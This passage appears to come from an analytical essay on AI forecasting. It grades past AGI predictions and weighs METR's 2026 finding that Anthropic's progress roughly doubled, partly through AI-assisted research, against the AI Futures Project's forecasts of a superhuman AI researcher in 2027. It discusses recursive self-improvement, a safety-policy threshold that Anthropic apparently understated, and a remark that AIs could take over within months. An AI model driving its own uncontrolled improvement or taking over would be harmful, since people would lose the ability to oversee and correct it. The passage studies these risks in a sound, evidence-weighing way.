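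The first and third entries come from *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), and the last comes from *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026). The first prediction failed. The second has until the end of December 2026 and looks almost certain to fail, since no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in November. Musk's predicted date slipped by 24 months in the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026. This resembles the old habit of predicting that AGI is a fixed number of years away, though the gap is now under two years instead of twenty.

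In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor graded this false. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic, but he had not originally limited it to his own company. He was right about the direction of change, and Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, though the share of lines AI writes doesn't measure how much of a programmer's work it has taken over.

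Sam Altman was more cautious in January 2025, writing that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change companies' output. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss. That seems fair outside programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that general-purpose agents struggled to gain wide use in 2025, as *AI 2027* had predicted they would. Coding agents were an exception. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, after its use grew more than tenfold in three months. Agents became far more capable in 2026, as their results on freelance projects show, but they have not yet changed the economy's total output much.

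The companies that promised self-driving cars everywhere by 2020 correctly predicted that the technology would work, but their date was at least six years too early.

### When skeptics were wrong

Skeptics have also made predictions that failed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would appear within a year. Gary Marcus called a forecast by Schmidt about mathematics that month "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was wrong by a couple of months at most. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his midterm exams and bet that no AI would reliably earn A's on his midterms before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A about two months later. Taylor admits that she wrongly expected AI to fail through 2025 at a word puzzle with strict rules about repetition.

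Marcus's forecasts have been more accurate when he names specific tasks. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Taylor graded this correct. Skeptics have been most accurate when doubting that AI would soon do everything, and least accurate when declaring a particular kind of test or problem out of reach.

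### Comparing ten-year forecasts

Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967, or in early 1968 counting from publication, and none of their four predictions had clearly come true. The best chess program, MIT's Mac Hack, had begun to enter human tournaments but played like an ordinary amateur. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In mathematics, a program called SAM had helped to find a lemma about lattices, which was new but hardly an important theorem. The composer Iannis Xenakis had written admired music with the help of an IBM computer, though he chose the rules and edited the output. Psychologists had started to describe the mind as processing information, but most of their theories were not programs.

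Four predictions are a small sample. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of coming true, all four would fail one time in 16. But Simon said flatly that these things would happen. If he was 80% sure of each, he should have expected all four to fail only one time in 625, again assuming independence.

A 2016 survey is a fairer comparison for this record than forecasts made one year ahead. In the survey, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 achievements, many of them about ten years away. Alexander scored it in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six achievements had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, the even split expected from an unbiased group. The researchers correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, but their date of about 2021 for folding laundry as well as the best humans was too early. Their date for proving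 theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066, about forty years too late.

When the survey was repeated in 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine achievements came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, an AI had beaten leading professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more of the achievements, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The typical date slipped by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. If he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly due to luck.

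### From test scores to AGI dates

Epoch AI could check whether a good record on such questions makes someone's AGI date more believable, because the 421 forecasters had also given dates for HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

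In both the 2016 survey and the later one, researchers' forecasts for human-level machines depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, the median date was 2061 under one wording and 2138 under another. The researchers have forecast individual achievements well, but that record can't support both dates.

An accurate forecast supports one view of AGI over another only if the two views led to different forecasts. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, estimated the chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said over 16% and Christiano said under 8%. An AI did win gold by then, a result at least twice as likely under Yudkowsky's estimate as under Christiano's. Someone who had trusted the two equally should have moved from 50% to about 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view, a modest shift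 for a result both had thought unlikely.

The same result should do little to settle disagreements between other pairs of forecasters. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what a high score means. If both expected the scores that models reached, those scores are not evidence for one forecaster's view over the other's.

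But people who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress on tests have a reason to revise their forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030. While the survey was still open, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about what the experts had expected for the end of the year. Reaching eight hours from there takes less than one and a half doublings, or five to ten months at the doubling times METR has measured, so 2030 looks about three years too late. An expert whose median of 2050 for AGI depended on that slower pace should now give an earlier date, though how much earlier depends on what else the expert thinks AGI requires.

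Forecasting skill may not last even from one year to the next. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters for 2025. In January 2026, she gave an 80% chance that time horizons would be below about 40 hours at the end of the year, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She soon judged this forecast too low and raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. November's figure of about a work week was at the edge of her first range and well short of her new estimate.

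### Effects on output and employment

The small economic effects so far are the main evidence that forecasters can predict scores correctly but misjudge their consequences. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds none. People who expected a sudden shock to the job market were wrong, including some of the 2025 respondents, who thought it would make the public much more worried about technology.

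AI's revenue and its share of work have grown faster than most forecasters expected, but both are still small. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so even if all that revenue had come from American customers, it would amount to only a third of 1%. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working time and AI saved a third of that time, the saving would be about 2% of all working time. Spread over several years, a gain of that size is difficult to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity.

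The gap between benchmark scores and economic effects has two possible explanations, with different consequences for AGI dates. Benchmarks may leave out much of what jobs require, in which case AGI is approaching more slowly than rising scores suggest. Or companies may not have had time to use everything the models can do, in which case small economic effects reveal little about when AGI will arrive. Radiology partly supports both, since the job includes much more than reading scans and the payment rules would keep physicians involved even if AI read scans perfectly. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work favors the first explanation, because the models fell short even with no delay in adoption. The rapid growth in revenue doesn't clearly favor either explanation, but it counts against the idea that customers find the models useless.

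AI might also change employment first in ways that total figures hide. Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worries that AI is absorbing the routine tasks on which beginners learn, though the article's figures show a shortage of imaging staff. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and has since put more emphasis on the work it may create. Also in 2025, Guive Assadi, another forecaster in Taylor's collection, gave less than a 30% chance that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six-month period in the following five years. Both forecasts run until 2030.

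## Do forecasts that count on AI speeding up AI research outrun the evidence?

The shortest current timelines assume that test scores will keep rising and that AI will do a growing share of the research that improves AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

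Good (1962) reasoned that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for slightly more. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, according to Open Philanthropy's history of early forecasts. In 1970 he estimated that it would arrive in about 1994.

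Both dates passed without anyone building the machine that the argument starts from. Good was wrong about how soon this would be possible, but that doesn't show what such a machine would do next. The argument also leaves out how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design. Yudkowsky later treated this as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by working on its own improvement.

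Today's version of the argument doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine, because AI that only helps human researchers could already speed up progress. Researchers can look for this effect by checking whether progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause. METR tried to check both at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points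 out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
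| Anthropic's models, across other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, or almost two years' worth in one year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was about 1.7 before recent unreleased models were included. With public models alone, a reader could still argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace.

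METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its models may be the better guide. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

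Lewis's objection that capability indexes are not interval scales also applies to the 1.9 figure, because METR compared gains at different points on the index. The figure is reasonable evidence that something sped up, but its exact value depends partly on how the index spaces its points.

### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. That rules out the most obvious alternative explanation but leaves others, such as better training methods that people would have found without AI.

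Reasoning models are one alternative explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI examined an earlier acceleration and found that reasoning models had made a one-time jump in performance and were also improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before developers had released any reasoning models, so it averages a slower period with a faster one. Some of the later speed-up may therefore reflect the switch to reasoning models. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% refers only to the current pace.

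Neither staff surveys nor counts of code establish how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's employees informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

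METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

### What readers can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any nonpublic information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

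METR also disclosed reasons to be cautious about its own judgment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access if it criticizes a company's redactions. METR's staff disagreed on some points, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, which gives a skeptic another reason to suspect exaggeration. But its public estimate had been lower than METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its published risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.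 METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI, as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. If anything, Anthropic therefore seems to have understated the acceleration in public.

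### From METR's report to 2027

The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts five days after METR's report, which it named as the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The arithmetic is roughly to take 80% of the extra speed and add it to the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

By this measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although many of the scenario's other predictions had come true late. In August, even the fastest version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

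They used several methods to reach that date. "Research taste" in the first row means judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Employees' reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
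| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more speed than the last, at a steadily rising rate | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software improvements are enough to sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, filtered | AI's help feeds back into progress, starting from a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

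The first three methods extend recent trends without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further. They still give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast for the first milestone depends mainly on whether the recent rate is real and whether the forecasters judged the remaining distance correctly, rather than on an intelligence explosion. The project's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 does depend on strong feedback, because that milestone would have to follow the first within months.

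Davidson's model can't supply evidence for that feedback, because its date applies only if the feedback is strong enough. The filtered model has a different weakness. The forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. If a model gave less than a 4% probability to what apparently happened, the few histories that remain may match for the wrong reasons. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the forecasters also required the histories to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

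The project may instead have trusted METR's number too much. If METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers is a better guide, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. To reach even odds, someone who initially gives a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's public estimates seem too uncertain to provide such strong evidence on their own. The redacted evidence might be strong enough, but accepting it means trusting METR's judgment.

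Others revised their views in the same weeks. Patel opened his case for superintelligence by 2030 with METR's finding. Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months, and Mowshowitz also lists him among those who responded to the report. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were responding to the same report.

### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

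A month earlier, however, Google DeepMind had reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It said that humans remained involved, even though some parts of the work were becoming automated. *Decrypt* reported in October that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

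Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *The News International*. Both statements may be true, because AI can help a great deal without speeding up overall progress if it only offsets the rising difficulty of the work. The statements also served different purposes, since a safety report that finds no acceleration makes a release easier to justify, while an interview about recent successes can promote the company's technology.

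Google's finding means that nobody should apply Anthropic's rate to the whole industry. It doesn't refute METR's finding, since Anthropic may be further along or use AI differently. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) made the skeptical case in September, before either report came out, so neither side could use them yet.

### Why twice the progress may take ten times the labor

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. Skeptics say this limits what automated researchers could achieve, because a company with a million of them would still have to wait for its chips. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) uses the same limit to argue that AI must already be helping a lot. If extra research labor adds so little to overall progress, a doubling of progress implies a very large increase in labor.

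AI progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve about 2.5 to three times as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if methods used to account for half of progress, they must now contribute three times as much, because the other half hasn't changed. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she uses a range of two to three times.

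She then assumes that labor and experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times the labor, a very uncertain estimate. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. That is more useful than ten times the staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

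The result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement proves little. METR had good reasons to distrust such surveys, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on giving labor and experiments equal weight. If experiments matter more than she assumes, AI would have needed to help even more to double progress. METR's finding would then be harder to believe, and future improvements in AI researchers would bring smaller gains.

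### The same model with and without diminishing returns

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple model shows how much depends on that condition. Let one step be the amount of progress Anthropic used to make in a year. At twice the old rate, the first step takes six months. Suppose that each step multiplies the speed of research by *b*, and that each step requires *d* times as much research as the one before. Step number *k* then takes

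*t* = 6 × (*d*/*b*)^(*k* − 1) months

Suppose first that there are no diminishing returns, so *d* is 1, and that research speed doubles at each step, so *b* is 2. The steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Eight steps, which would have taken eight years at the old rate, take just under 12 months. This is Good's explosion, because the total never exceeds 12 months however many steps there are.

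If each step instead requires twice as much research as the last, the doubled speed cancels the doubled work, so every step takes six months and eight steps take four years. AI improves as much at each step as before, but there is no explosion.

Limited computing power for experiments also weakens the feedback. If each step doubles research labor but Cotra's square root applies, research speed rises by only about 41%. Eight steps then take the times in the last column:

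| Research needed for each step, compared with the last | Research speed doubles | Research speed rises by 41% |
|---|---|---|
| The same (*d* = 1) | 12 months | 19 months |
| 50% more (*d* = 1.5) | 22 months | 5 years |
| Twice as much (*d* = 2) | 4 years | 18 years |

As a forecast, 18 years is too pessimistic. It is longer than the eight years at the old rate because the model leaves out growth in staff and chips, which has sustained progress until now. But 12 months is too optimistic. By Cotra's account, companies needed that growth just to keep up a steady pace, so research must have been getting harder and *d* must be above 1.

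Nobody outside Anthropic can say how far above. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details about bottlenecks, among other things. The public therefore lacks the evidence that would help most in choosing between the rows of the table.

The AI Futures Project's two figures are weak evidence for continued acceleration. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, progress became about 40% faster in six months, even after any diminishing returns. But METR's uncertainty about the November figure is larger than the whole increase. Three weeks after METR published, Erdil still gave only about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI that outperforms experts.

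Another year of measurements should help. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, AI's contribution would probably still be growing, because Cotra's reasoning implies that sustaining a faster pace takes more and more labor. But diminishing returns would be offsetting that growth, and Anthropic's path would be closer to the four-year case than the 12-month one. If the rate instead rose to three or four times the old one without faster growth in computing power, feedback would be the most likely explanation.
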